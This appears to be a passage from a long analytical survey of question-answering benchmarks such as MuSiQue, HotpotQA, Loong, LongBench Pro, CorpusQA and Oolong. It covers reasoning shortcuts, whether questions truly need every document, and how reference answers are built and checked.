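The same team, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), then tried to avoid the problem when writing the questions for *MuSiQue*. They started with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step of a question right with probability p, it answers a question with k steps correctly with probability p^k, which for p = 0.9 is 81% for two steps and 66% for four. Suppose the model can also answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability r. Skipping the earlier steps then gives the right answer more often whenever r is greater than p^k, and this becomes more likely as questions get longer, because p^k shrinks and r does not.

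Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions with two to four steps, from five existing sets of one-step questions. Two questions can be combined if the answer to one is a name that appears in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

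A pair had to pass two filters before it could become part of a question:

- A trained model must fail to answer the opening question when it has no paragraphs. This removes questions that it can answer from memory.
- A trained model must fail to answer the follow-up question when the linking name is hidden, even though it has the right paragraph among nine distractors. In the example, the question would be "Who succeeded ___?"

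Only 26.5% of the follow-up questions passed their filter, compared with 74.5% of the opening questions. Crowd workers then wrote each remaining chain as a single question.

Trivedi and colleagues also chose distractors more carefully. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors among them support other questions in the same pool. When they drew the distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that saw the paragraphs but not the question could often identify the supporting ones, with an F1 of 66.4. With distractors from the pool, its F1 was 0.

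They compared MuSiQue with HotpotQA, using 20,000 training questions from each:

| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning (DiRe score) | 68.8 | 37.8 |

The best model with access to all the paragraphs scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues say this gap is about three times the one on earlier datasets. The model split each question into steps and answered them one by one. Its score fell from 57.9 on two-step questions to 28.1 on four-step ones, in line with the calculation. A model that answered in one go scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps, as one would expect if it mostly relied on the last step, although the result doesn't prove that it did.

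Without the filters, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2. It rose to 85.1 when Trivedi and colleagues randomly split the questions into training and test sets, because the same one-step questions then appeared in both.

The DiRe score of 37.8, from a model given the evidence in separate parts, is only about ten points below the 47.3 that the same type of model scored when given everything together. The probe's method raises its score on longer questions, since it takes the best result from several ways of dividing the evidence, but a good part of MuSiQue evidently remained open to shortcuts. A harder version of the dataset adds an unanswerable copy of each question, made by removing every paragraph that contains the answer to one of its steps. On that version, the one-paragraph model's score falls to 2.3 and the best full-input model's to 34.8.

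### What a failed test leaves open

If a model answers a question correctly without one of its documents more often than luck would explain, the question has a shortcut. If the model fails, there may still be a shortcut it didn't find. The Namibia question passed MuSiQue's memory filter because a model from around 2020 couldn't answer its first step without help, but a current large model almost certainly knows both presidents.

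Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can contain a shortcut even when models given only part of the input fail. They used a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence. A in the premise and B in the hypothesis meant "implies", for example, while A and F meant "contradicts" and A and D meant "neither". They chose the combinations so that no code word alone indicated the answer. A model that sees only one sentence can therefore only guess, but a model that sees both can use the code words to get a perfect score without understanding either sentence.

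Real data contains milder versions of this. On a widely used set of such sentence pairs, a model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although a person would find that noun useless. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed free of shortcuts.

A one-paragraph test can't detect a shortcut that relies on a few words from each of two paragraphs. Filtering questions against a weak model can also miss shortcuts. Feng and colleagues mention SWAG, a multiple-choice set whose makers selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple models. BERT, which was much stronger and saw the full input, then solved it easily.

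### Whether models take the shortcuts

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object to the opposite inference, that a model must be using a shortcut because one exists. They compare the situation to teaching a person with examples that allow cheating. Someone who sees only the part that gives away the answer has to cheat, but someone who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

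They tested this on the same kind of sentence pairs, choosing mostly examples that a simpler model could get right from the hypothesis alone. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted the original premise, which put her in a green field, so they rewrote the premise to put her in the Sahara. A model relying on the hypothesis would still give the old label. The full-input model was clearly using the premise, though not always enough. It gave the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of change, but in only 42% for the eighth, where a previously neutral hypothesis now followed from the premise.

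Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) ran a broader test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, using ten datasets, including three of reading comprehension. They swapped one part of the input for the same part of an unrelated example and checked whether the model changed its answer. Models' reliance on shortcuts varied with the task and the data. GPT-3 became less sensitive to these swaps when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its accuracy went up, so a rising score can hide growing reliance on a shortcut.

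The objection also applies to the DiRe probe, though less strongly than to the single-paragraph models. The probe tests the full-input model itself, but a model that can find India from separate parts might still use the date when it has both paragraphs. Finding out would require changing the date and seeing whether the answer changes. The probe also penalizes a model that has already learned one of the facts and connects it properly to the other, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. The 17.5 points are therefore better read as what the probe could not attribute to disconnected reasoning than as an exact measure of how often XLNet combined facts.

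*Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) ran a similar test on larger models, replacing two of HotpotQA's distractors with invented paragraphs that formed a false chain. One question asks who remade a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway, and the answer is Adam Dawes. The invented paragraphs described a 1983 game by Atari and its remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 switched its answer to Fields, even though Atari was the wrong company. Such chains lowered the models' F1 by up to 45% of its original value, while people had no trouble with them. The models were following a chain of facts, which a one-paragraph model cannot do, but they didn't check every link against the question. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may be more careful.

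### What later benchmarks adopted

Chen and Durrett recommended that anyone building such a dataset first test it with a model that cannot combine sentences. Several later projects have done something similar, including WildTrace with its single-clue check. The quality scoring guide for *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-step questions, gives a question full credit on one criterion only if the solver has to complete every step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the distinction between whether a shortcut exists and whether a model uses it, and applies it to models that look for errors in the work of AI agents.

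HotpotQA's comparison questions make documents necessary in another way. In a bridge question, only one paragraph contains the answer, so a model that recognizes that paragraph can ignore the other. When the question is which of two people was born first, neither paragraph contains the answer, and a model needs a birth date from each. Loong and similar benchmarks extend this approach from two short paragraphs to many long documents.

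## How Loong spreads evidence across long documents

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released Loong in June 2024. It has 1,600 questions, 905 in Chinese and 695 in English. On average, each question comes with 11 documents totaling about 110,000 tokens. Earlier benchmarks had mostly reached such lengths by adding filler. Wang and colleagues wanted every document to matter, and they write in the abstract that "ignoring any document will lead to the failure of the answer".

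Some of Loong's tasks require every document, but 250 of its questions are designed not to. For several hundred others, whether every document is needed depends on which documents come with the question.

### Choosing the documents

Loong's collection consists mainly of 574 financial reports, 629 Chinese court judgments and 764 academic papers. There are 700 questions about reports, 500 about judgments and 400 about papers. With 11 documents per question, the average document appears in about nine questions.

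The questions fall into four bands by input length: 323 have inputs of 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, 564 of 50,000 to 100,000, 481 of 100,000 to 200,000, and 232 of 200,000 to 250,000. Inputs in the longest band did not fit in the context windows of many models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a window of 128,000 tokens.

Wang and colleagues collected documents that were recent, long, free to download, easy to convert to plain text, from an official source, and sortable by some attribute such as case type or research topic. The company reports came from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and cninfo, a Chinese site for company filings. The court judgments came from China Judge Online, and the papers from the preprint server arXiv. All the judgments and nearly all the reports and papers date from 2024. The older reports and papers were included for questions about trends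 and chains of citations.

Recent documents are less likely to be in a model's training data, although this protection weakens with each new generation of models. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), which proposes a new way for AI systems to fetch content from publishers, used 50 of Loong's English comparison questions in its experiments. Without any documents, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered almost none of them correctly, which suggests that the protection still worked.

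### Writing the questions

To write a question about 11 long documents and be sure of the answer, a person would have to read them all. Wang and colleagues avoided most of this work by first reducing each document to a few facts.

For financial reports, Loong uses several hundred hand-picked attributes, such as cash holdings or total shares outstanding, and GPT-4o extracted their values from each report. Questions could then be written from these values without going back to the reports. For legal judgments, Loong keeps the categories China Judge Online already uses, which are case type and cause of action (the legal ground for the case). A set of rules splits each judgment into the facts of the case and the verdict. For academic papers, Loong takes citation links from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, and uses scripts that follow the papers' bibliography files to find chains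 in which each paper cites the one before.

Wang and colleagues turned these facts into questions in two ways. For some questions, they used rules to fill in templates from documents that were already sorted. For example, once the case type of every judgment is known, a program can generate both a question asking for the judgments to be sorted by type and its answer. GPT-4o wrote the other questions and their answers from the condensed facts, following a description of one of the four task types. After checking, they selected the final 1,600 from 2,814 candidates.

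This method makes it easy to spread evidence over many documents, but each report contributes very little, because a question written from a list of extracted values needs only one value per report. According to *From Crawled to Published*, an English comparison question in Loong typically involves three company filings totaling about 87,000 tokens. If each value is in a 30-token line, the evidence is about 0.1% of the input. A value may also appear more than once, since Yuan and colleagues found that financial reports often repeat their figures.

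*Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) condensed the evidence behind each of Loong's 1,600 questions into the most suitable format, which was a table for more than half of them (823), a graph for 400 and text for 377. The number of graphs equals the number of questions about papers, which would make sense because those questions are all about which papers cite which.

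The legal questions probably require more reading, because a reader has to understand the facts of a case to match it with the court's verdict, and those facts can take up much of a judgment.

### The tasks

Wang and colleagues divide the questions into four task types, three of which have sub-tasks. The examples below are shortened versions of theirs.

| Task type | Sub-task | Questions | Example |
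|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight locating (250) | None | 250 | Which judgment is about the crime of endangering public security? |
| Comparison (300) | Sequential enumeration | 87 | List the companies' cash and cash equivalents in ascending order. |
| | Extremum acquisition | 143 | Which company has the highest total non-current assets? |
| | Range awareness | 70 | How many companies have more than 10 million shares outstanding? |
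| Clustering (641) | Report integration | 250 | Group the companies by whether they have at least 10 million shares outstanding. |
| | Citation and reference | 270 | Which of the other papers does this paper cite, and which cite it? |
| | Case classification | 121 | Sort the judgments into civil, enforcement and administrative cases. |
| Chain of reasoning (409) | Temporal analysis | 100 | How did Arvana's share capital change from 2021 to 2024? |
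| | Citation chain | 130 | What is the longest chain of papers in which each cites the one before? |
| | Link the links | 113 | Which verdict belongs to which judgment? |
| | Solitaire | 66 | Match the judgments to a given sequence of case types. |

In spotlight locating, the documents without the answer are decoys from the same field. Comparison questions require ordering values or checking them against a limit. Clustering questions, which make up 40% of the benchmark, require sorting documents into groups.

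The name "chain of reasoning" is a little misleading. Unlike HotpotQA's bridge questions, Loong's four chain sub-tasks do not clearly require a reader to finish one step before starting the next. A reader can find Arvana's share capital in each report separately and then put the figures in order. For a citation chain, a reader can note every citation link in one pass and connect them afterward. The difficulty is in combining the results, as it is in the other tasks.

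### The comparison with LongBench

To illustrate how their evidence differs from that of earlier benchmarks, Wang and colleagues set one question from LongBench next to one from Loong.

The LongBench question asks who wrote the novel behind a 1939 Goldwyn film in which Gary Cooper co-starred with the actor who played Phileas Fogg in *Around the World in 80 Days*. The reader is supposed to identify the actor as David Niven. But the first of the five passages describes a 1939 Goldwyn film with Gary Cooper and names the novelist, Charles L. Clifford, so the reader can ignore the part about Fogg. Of the other passages, one is about a snack brand called Phileas Fogg and another is about a sailing prize named after Jules Verne.

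The Loong question asks for the cash and cash equivalents of three companies in ascending order. Each of the three reports contains one of the figures:

- The Arena Group reports $4,003, in thousands.
- General Enterprise Ventures reports $549,755, in dollars. It says that it has no cash equivalents, so the figure is for cash alone.
- Broad Street Realty reports $14,631, in thousands.

The correct order is General Enterprise Ventures, Arena, Broad Street. A model that ignored the units would put General Enterprise Ventures last, and a model that skipped one of the reports would list only two companies.

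The example makes Wang and colleagues' aim clear. But they chose only one question from each benchmark, so it doesn't show how common such questions are in Loong, or how common questions like the one about the film are in LongBench. They also compare Loong with seven other benchmarks and credit only Loong with "high evidence dispersion", but this is a yes-or-no judgment rather than a measurement.

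### Which tasks need every document

The abstract's claim that every document is needed holds to different degrees depending on the form of the sub-task. Leaving out a document makes the answer wrong or incomplete if the document is strongly needed, but only uncertain if it is weakly needed.

The 458 questions in sequential enumeration, report integration and case classification mostly do require every document, as Loong claims. Each document contributes an entry to the answer, so leaving one out makes the answer incomplete. *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* describes such a failure, in which the system lost the figure for a company called CirTran while condensing the reports into a table, so the model's answer was wrong.

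There are two exceptions. The instructions for financial questions let a model ignore any part of the question whose content isn't in the reports. If a company's report lacks the figure, the company drops out of the answer, so its report is only weakly needed. A model that overlooks a figure could also leave the company out, thinking the instruction applies. In case classification, a missing judgment can sometimes be classified by elimination. The published example has one civil case, one enforcement case and two administrative ones. A reader without the civil case would find no civil cases among the rest, and could infer that the missing one is civil if every type has to occur at least once.

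The 213 maximum and range questions can often still be answered correctly when a report is left out, because only the reports with the highest value or with values in the range are strongly needed.

The experiments in *From Crawled to Published* suggest that models benefit from this in practice. Its system searched the filings and gave gpt-5-mini only the best-matching passages. For the 50 comparison questions, the search found only about 40% to 60% of the required evidence, but gpt-5-mini answered 63% correctly. Since the model could answer almost none of these questions from memory, *From Crawled to Published* calls them "guessable-by-elimination". In 70% of the cases where the answer was right although evidence was missing, the right company's name appeared in one of the passages, and the model picked it without having all the figures to compare. In the other 30%, the model had neither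 the name nor the figures and guessed correctly among the companies in the question.

The sample is small, and the questions were slightly easier to guess than the originals because they included company names. Loong's questions refer to "the companies above", which a search program can't interpret, so the experimenters added the names. A model with the full reports can see the names anyway, so it could make the same kind of guess.

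The 270 citation-and-reference questions give the model one main paper and a set of candidates. Candidates that cite the main paper or are cited by it are strongly needed because they belong in the answer. Those it cites are needed only for their titles, since the main paper's bibliography contains the rest of the evidence. Unrelated candidates are weakly needed because the reader has to check that they don't cite the main paper. Wang and colleagues don't say how many candidates are unrelated.

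In the 130 citation-chain questions, every paper on the longest chain is strongly needed, and any paper off the chain is weakly needed because it might have made the chain longer. If all the papers are on the chain, a model could get the chain right by sorting them by date, without looking at any bibliographies, because papers normally cite only earlier work.

The 100 temporal questions are more likely to include redundant documents, because successive annual reports repeat some of the same figures. If the four figures for Arvana come from four such reports, a reader can do without any one of them except the last. US quarterly reports usually show figures for the end of the previous financial year instead of the previous quarter, so a trend over several quarters would be harder to recover if a report were missing.

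Loong's Link the links task (113 questions) involves matching judgments to verdicts. If there are as many verdicts as judgments, a reader can find the last match by elimination. The published example avoids this by offering six verdicts for four judgments, so a reader who has matched three judgments still has three verdicts to choose from for the fourth. If the other questions also have spare verdicts, every judgment is strongly needed.

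Solitaire (66 questions) has the opposite problem. No single document is needed in its published example, provided that each case type has exactly one judgment. The example gives four case types, and the answer assigns them judgments 3, 1, 4 and 6. Judgments 2 and 5 are apparently unused, so a reader who lacks one of them can still match all four types. A reader who lacks judgment 6 can match the first three types and infer that the missing judgment fits the fourth.

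Loong's 250 spotlight locating questions each need only one document by design, and Wang and colleagues describe the others as noise unrelated to the question. The abstract's claim that every document is needed therefore can't apply to these questions. Some can be answered without even the one document they are about. If exactly one of five judgments concerns endangering public security, a reader who has ruled out four can name the fifth without opening it.

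The table adds up the questions in each class.

| Documents needed | Sub-tasks | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strongly, with minor exceptions | Sequential enumeration, report integration, case classification | 458 | 29% |
| All, but some may be only weakly needed | Extremum acquisition, range awareness, citation and reference, citation chain | 613 | 38% |
| Some may not be needed at all | Temporal analysis, link the links, solitaire | 279 | 17% |
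| One at most | Spotlight locating | 250 | 16% |

If the claim that every document is needed means that skipping any document makes the answer wrong, the form of the question supports it for about 29% of Loong. The true share could be as high as 61% (971 questions) if the citation questions contain no unrelated papers and every link-the-links question has spare verdicts. The claim is certainly false for about a quarter of the benchmark, because the 250 spotlight questions and the 143 maximum questions can't meet this standard.

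At least 1,071 of Loong's 1,600 questions (67%) need every document in the weak sense that a reader who skips one can't be sure of the answer. This is still a large improvement on padded questions, but the average score over all 1,600 mixes these questions with the rest, so it isn't a pure measure of whether a model uses every document.

### Later descriptions

Later papers differ in how much of the original claim they repeat. *SPD-RAG* (2026), which assigns a separate AI agent to each document, describes Loong as a benchmark "where every document is relevant", even though the paper lists the four task types. Belcak and colleagues more carefully write that a question "typically" depends on several documents. *Realize What Matters* (2026) correctly states that the evidence for a spotlight question is in a single document among similar decoys. It leaves out the shortest length band because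 it uses Loong to study what happens as inputs grow.

Loong doesn't mark the evidence in its documents, so researchers who want to study more closely whether every document is needed must first find the evidence themselves. *From Crawled to Published* used rules and a language model to do this, and found clean evidence for only about 50 of the 80 suitable comparison questions.

### No deletion check

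Wang and colleagues don't report removing one document at a time to see whether a question's answer changed, either in the paper or in the instructions for their code. They support the claim that every document is needed with the way they made the questions, the example from the reports, and the poor scores of systems that retrieve only a few passages.

Loong's evaluation accidentally included a crude test of whether every document is needed. When a set of documents was too long for a model, the evaluation left out the documents that didn't fit. With a window of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o must have lost more than a third of the text in every question of the longest band. It still got full marks on 8% of the comparison questions and 7% of the chain-of-reasoning questions in that band, or about three out of 40 and four out of 57. Some of these may be marking errors, since another model graded the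 answers, and some were probably lucky, but it would be surprising if every missing document had been necessary. GPT-4o got no full marks on the 88 clustering questions, but this isn't good evidence that grouping needs every document, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for all the documents and got none either.

Running a model on every question with each document removed in turn would take about 17,600 runs and 1.8 billion input tokens. Many of the questions can be checked without a model, though. Where the answer follows from extracted values or court categories, a program could remove one company or judgment from the list, recompute the answer and compare it with the original. With very little computation, this would identify every maximum question whose answer stays the same when a report is omitted, and how many of its reports can be omitted.

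## Producing reference answers that depend on every document

Working out reference answers by hand for all 1,600 of Loong's questions would take about 8,800 hours of reading, or more than four years of full-time work. The average input is 110,000 tokens, or about 83,000 words, which takes about 5.5 hours to read once at 250 words a minute. Adding a second reader to catch mistakes would double the total.

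Much of this reading would be repetition, since the average Loong document appears in about nine questions. Reading each document only once would take roughly 1,000 hours, but the reader would have to write down everything that might be needed to answer any later question. Most benchmarks of this kind use some version of this approach. A person or a model reads the documents one at a time, and a program can often combine the recorded information.

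### What people can check

For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) paid 97 students and graduates of leading universities to write difficult questions about long documents. The writers uploaded documents that they had already read or used. The benchmark has 503 multiple-choice questions, 125 of them about several documents, and the inputs average 104,000 words.

An accepted question earned its writer 100 yuan (about $14), plus up to 50 yuan for length and 50 for difficulty. A reviewer earned 25 yuan per question. At these rates the whole set cost roughly 90,000 yuan, or about $12,000, assuming one review per question. The cost was this low only because the writers already knew their documents. Reading more than 128,000 words takes over eight hours, and the bonus for an input that long was only 50 yuan.

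The reviewers, who had not read the documents, first tried to answer each question using search tools, and could give up after 15 minutes. On questions about several financial reports, which had a median input of 129,000 words, they spent a median of seven minutes. Across all multi-document questions, they chose the right option 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then saw the writer's answer and evidence and judged whether the answer was correct.

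As a final check, Bai and colleagues examined 70 questions and judged 68 of the answers fully correct. With such a small sample, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. They also compared each answer with the evidence its writer had supplied, which can show that the evidence supports the answer but not that the writer found all of it. They told writers of legal, financial and government questions that every document had to contribute to the answer. But they also told all writers to avoid questions that required counting large numbers, where overlooked evidence matters most.

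Checking answers by hand becomes impossible at greater lengths. For *CorpusQA*, a benchmark with inputs of up to 10 million tokens, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a human expert 12 questions at each of four lengths and up to 90 minutes per question. At the shortest length, up to 128,000 tokens, the expert answered nine correctly and took 18 minutes on average. At 1 million tokens, the expert answered six correctly and ran out of time or gave up on a third of the questions. At 4 million and 10 million tokens, the expert answered none. The longest inputs average 7.8 million tokens, which would take about 390 hours to read.

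### How Loong's makers checked their answers

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o for much of the reading and checked its work in three stages. First, GPT-4o had to quote the passage that supported each answer, which they report made its answers significantly more accurate. It then reread the original text and corrected its own mistakes. Finally, people reviewed the questions and removed the unreasonable or poor ones.

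For this last stage, Wang and colleagues recruited a group of experts for each of three domains (finance, law and research papers), all proficient in English and Chinese. The experts searched the documents for evidence and judged whether it matched the answer. Wang and colleagues list the time and effort this took as a limitation of Loong, and cost was one reason they covered only three domains.

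They dropped 43% of the candidate questions, but some of these may have been correct, because the selection also had to balance lengths, tasks and languages. In describing these checks, they don't give an error rate for the finished answers or say how many answers the experts corrected.

GPT-4o could misread facts mainly in the 700 financial questions, because the court categories and citation links already existed. If a financial question asks for one figure from each company, an expert can check the answer fairly quickly, because 11 reports require only 11 searches. If it asks how many documents meet a condition, the expert doesn't know how many matches to expect and may stop searching too early.

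### How errors accumulate

If an answer combines n values, each right with probability p, and the errors are independent, all n are right with probability p^n. If each value is right 99% of the time, an answer that needs 11 values is right about 90% of the time, and one that needs 100 values is right about 37% of the time.

| Accuracy of each value | Answer needs 11 values | 100 values | 1,000 values |
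|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 57% | 0.6% | practically never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If each answer needs 100 values, each value has to be right 99.95% of the time for 95% of the answers to be right. People copying figures out of long reports are unlikely to be that accurate.

The formula assumes that any wrong value makes the answer wrong. This is true of a sum or a sorted list of figures, unless errors cancel, but not of a maximum. In the earlier example of five companies, misreading E's revenue of 9 million dollars as 8 million leaves the maximum unchanged, but misreading it as 90 million changes it. A wrong value matters most where a missing document would, so the questions that best force a model to use every document also have the reference answers that are hardest to get right.

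Wrong reference answers can also change which model appears to be better. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. Correcting the errors in the image collection ImageNet did not change the ranking of models. But if the share of mislabeled images had been about six percentage points higher, a smaller model would have overtaken a larger one on the corrected labels, because the larger model was better at reproducing the mistakes. Answers that combine 11 values can have an error rate of that size even when 99% of the values are right.

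### Models draft and people verify

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write the questions for *LongBench Pro* and people check them. The benchmark, which is not by the team behind LongBench, has 1,500 questions in English and Chinese about documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received a document and a task description and drafted candidate questions, each with an answer, a worked solution and an explanation of how the question fit the task. A person then chose the best of three candidates and made small corrections, or moved on to another document if none was usable. The worked solution saves the most time because the checker can follow it to the relevant passages instead of searching for them.

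Chen and colleagues then looked for omissions. In their experience, models are better than people at proposing items for an answer but worse at judging whether an item belongs. They therefore collected answers to each question from five models. Two annotators separately checked every item in the reference answer, then searched the models' answers for correct items missing from the reference. If either annotator suspected a problem, an expert decided whether to rebuild the question.

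In an audit of 300 questions, 97.3% of the answers were fully correct and eight had errors. Chen and colleagues describe the errors as minor deviations that change the overall score by only 0.96 points. From a sample of this size, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 5%. But 11 of the 25 task types in the average depend only on a local part of the text. If all eight errors were in the other 14 types, the error rate there would be about 5%.

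They also timed people alone, models alone, and the two together as each wrote a set of questions and answers for the same 50 documents. The time people needed alone rose exponentially with document length, while the time for the joint method rose only slowly. Models alone were quick at every length.

Three experts then rated the quality of each set from 0 to 1. The joint method averaged 0.961, people alone 0.948 and models alone 0.896. The joint method scored only slightly higher than people alone, so its main benefit was saving time. People alone did worst on the correctness of the answers, however, because they left items out. Models alone did slightly better but invented items.

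If the drafting model and all five checking models overlook the same item, the annotators probably will too, and a later model that finds it will lose points for a correct item. The reference answers may also favor the models that helped write them. The five drafting models ranked first through fourth and sixth among the 46 models tested. Chen and colleagues chose them because they were strong, so the ranking doesn't prove an advantage, but a fairer comparison would use drafting models that aren't being tested.

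It is also less certain that the questions need the whole text. Chen and colleagues label each task type as needing either the full context or part of it, and a person confirms this by reading the drafting model's explanation. One of their full-context examples asks what can be inferred about a character in a long story from a conversation between passengers on a coach, so the question itself directs the reader to a single scene.

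Zhu and colleagues used a similar division of labor for their 362 questions about collections of papers. A model judged every question-passage pair and discarded the clear negatives, and people then verified the remaining candidates. People corrected only about 10% of the model's labels. But they saw few of the passages that the model had rejected, so a wrongly rejected match would probably go unnoticed and make the reference count too low.

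### Answers computed from a table

Lu and colleagues wanted answers that didn't depend on any person or model reading a long input. They produced the questions in CorpusQA in six steps:

1. Collect PDF documents, convert them to text, and keep only those with at least 10,240 tokens and plenty of tables and numbers.
2. Have three models extract the same fields from each document several times, such as revenue and stock price. Accept a value only if a clear majority of the extractions agree, and discard the whole document if any field has no majority.
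3. Write question templates by hand, and have a model reword and expand them.
4. Put the values from all the documents in one table, with a row for each company or university and a column for each field.
5. Have a model translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and run the query on the table. The result is the reference answer.
6. Give the tested model the question and the full text of the original documents, but not the table.

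One template asks which companies have higher basic than diluted earnings per share. Basic earnings per share are a company's profit divided by its existing shares. The diluted figure also counts shares that the company might have to issue, for instance to employees with stock options, so it is usually the same or a little lower. In SQL, the question becomes:

`SELECT company_name FROM financials WHERE basic_eps > diluted_eps;`

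Suppose the two figures are 2.10 and 2.05 for company A, 0.80 and 0.80 for company B, and 1.45 and 1.39 for company C. The query returns A and C. A model given the reports has to find both figures in each, including B's, to know that B doesn't belong on the list. The query takes the same fraction of a second for three companies as for several hundred.

Lu and colleagues describe the resulting answers as 100% accurate. This is true of step 5 if the table and the query are correct, so the accuracy of the answers depends on the quality of both.

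To audit the table, people checked 1,000 extracted records in each of two domains. They agreed with the models on 94.13% of the English education data and 98.97% of the Chinese financial data. Different reviewers then looked at every disagreement and found that the models were right each time. The other two domains, English financial reports and real estate, didn't need this check because their data came directly from structured sources.

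The accuracy of the reference answers depends largely on whether the second reviewers were right. Neither percentage is a whole number of records out of 1,000, so they probably count individual values. If the first reviewers had been right about the disagreements, an answer that combined 11 values would be right only about 51% of the time in the education data and 89% in the financial data. If the second reviewers were right, nearly all the answers are correct. Their judgments would be easier to trust if they had not known which values came from the models, but Lu and colleagues don't say whether they knew. A review of disagreements also can't find errors that the models and the first reviewers shared.

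The models' values should be accurate, though. If three models each misread a value 1% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. An answer that combined 100 such values would be right about 97% of the time. The models' mistakes are not fully independent, because a badly formatted table can mislead all three, but discarding documents without a majority removes many of these cases.

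Discarding them also makes the test less realistic, since an analyst can't drop a company from a comparison because its report is confusing. The documents that remain are those whose figures several models of 2025 could read consistently, so the questions mostly test how well a model finds and combines many clear figures. This is reasonable to test, but the scores don't measure how well models handle difficult reports.

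There is less evidence that the translation into SQL is correct, because the audit covered only the table. One published question asks for a comparison of the average graduation rates of large and small universities. The SQL query must contain a cutoff between large and small, but the question doesn't give one. A model could choose a different cutoff, calculate correctly and still be marked wrong.

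Zhu and colleagues list several such ambiguities and show how much they can change a count. In one example, the question is how many employees did not complete at least three safety courses. The answer is 189 if this means that they completed fewer than three, and 37 if it means that there are three courses they didn't finish. A person might notice the ambiguity, but a program just computes one of the two answers.

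### Documents written from records

Koshorek, Granot and colleagues (2025) reversed the steps in *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions*, starting with records and having a model turn them into documents. For their Hotels set, they defined a list of attributes, such as city, rating and number of stars, and generated values for 350 imaginary hotels. A model wrote a web page for each hotel, working some of the values into ordinary sentences. It also wrote questions about the records, such as whether the hotel with the most reviews has rooms available.

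This method requires no extraction. The answers are right as long as the model put every value on the page correctly, and no other model can know them from training. Without the documents, OpenAI's o3 answered only 5% of the Hotels questions correctly. But the pages are short, averaging about 600 tokens, and all describe the same kind of thing in much the same way, whereas real documents repeat themselves, contradict each other and use the same word for different quantities.

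Koshorek and colleagues also built a more realistic set from the 22 Wikipedia pages about soccer's World Cup tournaments from 1930 to 2022, which average about 19,000 tokens each. They filled in the 22 records by hand and removed the main summary table from each page to make the figures harder to find. However, o3 answered 71% of these questions correctly without seeing the pages, which Koshorek and colleagues attribute to the models' familiarity with Wikipedia. Most of a high score on these questions could therefore come from memory.

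Zhu and colleagues started from existing databases. A model wrote a text template for each table, and a program filled it with the rows. People had already written the questions and SQL queries for an earlier test of database skills. After manual checks, this produced 201 questions about 48 documents. The facts and answers are reliable, but the text is a table in sentence form, which a model can read almost as easily as the table itself.

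### Answers from existing labels

Bertsch and colleagues built Oolong without new annotation. For the synthetic half, they took ten collections of short texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as spam and ordinary messages or positive and negative film reviews. They drew texts from one collection until the input reached the desired length, and gave each text an invented date and user number. The tested model doesn't see the category labels, but a program can use them to compute how many texts are spam, which user wrote the most negative reviews, or whether a category became more common after a certain date.

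A mislabeled text can do more harm in Oolong than in a test where each text has its own question. Bertsch and colleagues ask 25 questions about each input, so one wrong label can affect many answers. To reduce this risk, they had two models of modest ability, GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick, classify every text, and removed those where both models' answers differed from the label. One was a news item about the soccer player Wayne Rooney and the World Cup, labeled "World" instead of "Sports". Others were merely hard to classify, such as the question "why do we need to lie?", posted under "Health".

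This screening removed very little. The share of removed texts ranged from none in a collection of metaphors to 0.635% in the spam collection, and was 0.042% for film reviews from IMDB. Northcutt and colleagues had examined IMDB reviews much more closely. A program flagged 1,310 suspicious labels in a set of 25,000, and five people looked at each. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the set, fewer than three people agreed with the label. Most of these had no majority for any alternative, but for 173 reviews, or 0.7% of the set, a majority chose the opposite label.

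The share of clearly wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues found is thus about 16 times the share that Bertsch and colleagues removed. Either the screening missed most of the wrong labels, or the two percentages measure different things. The screening catches a wrong label only if both models disagree with it, and models that saw these well-known reviews in training may have learned the labels, including the wrong ones.

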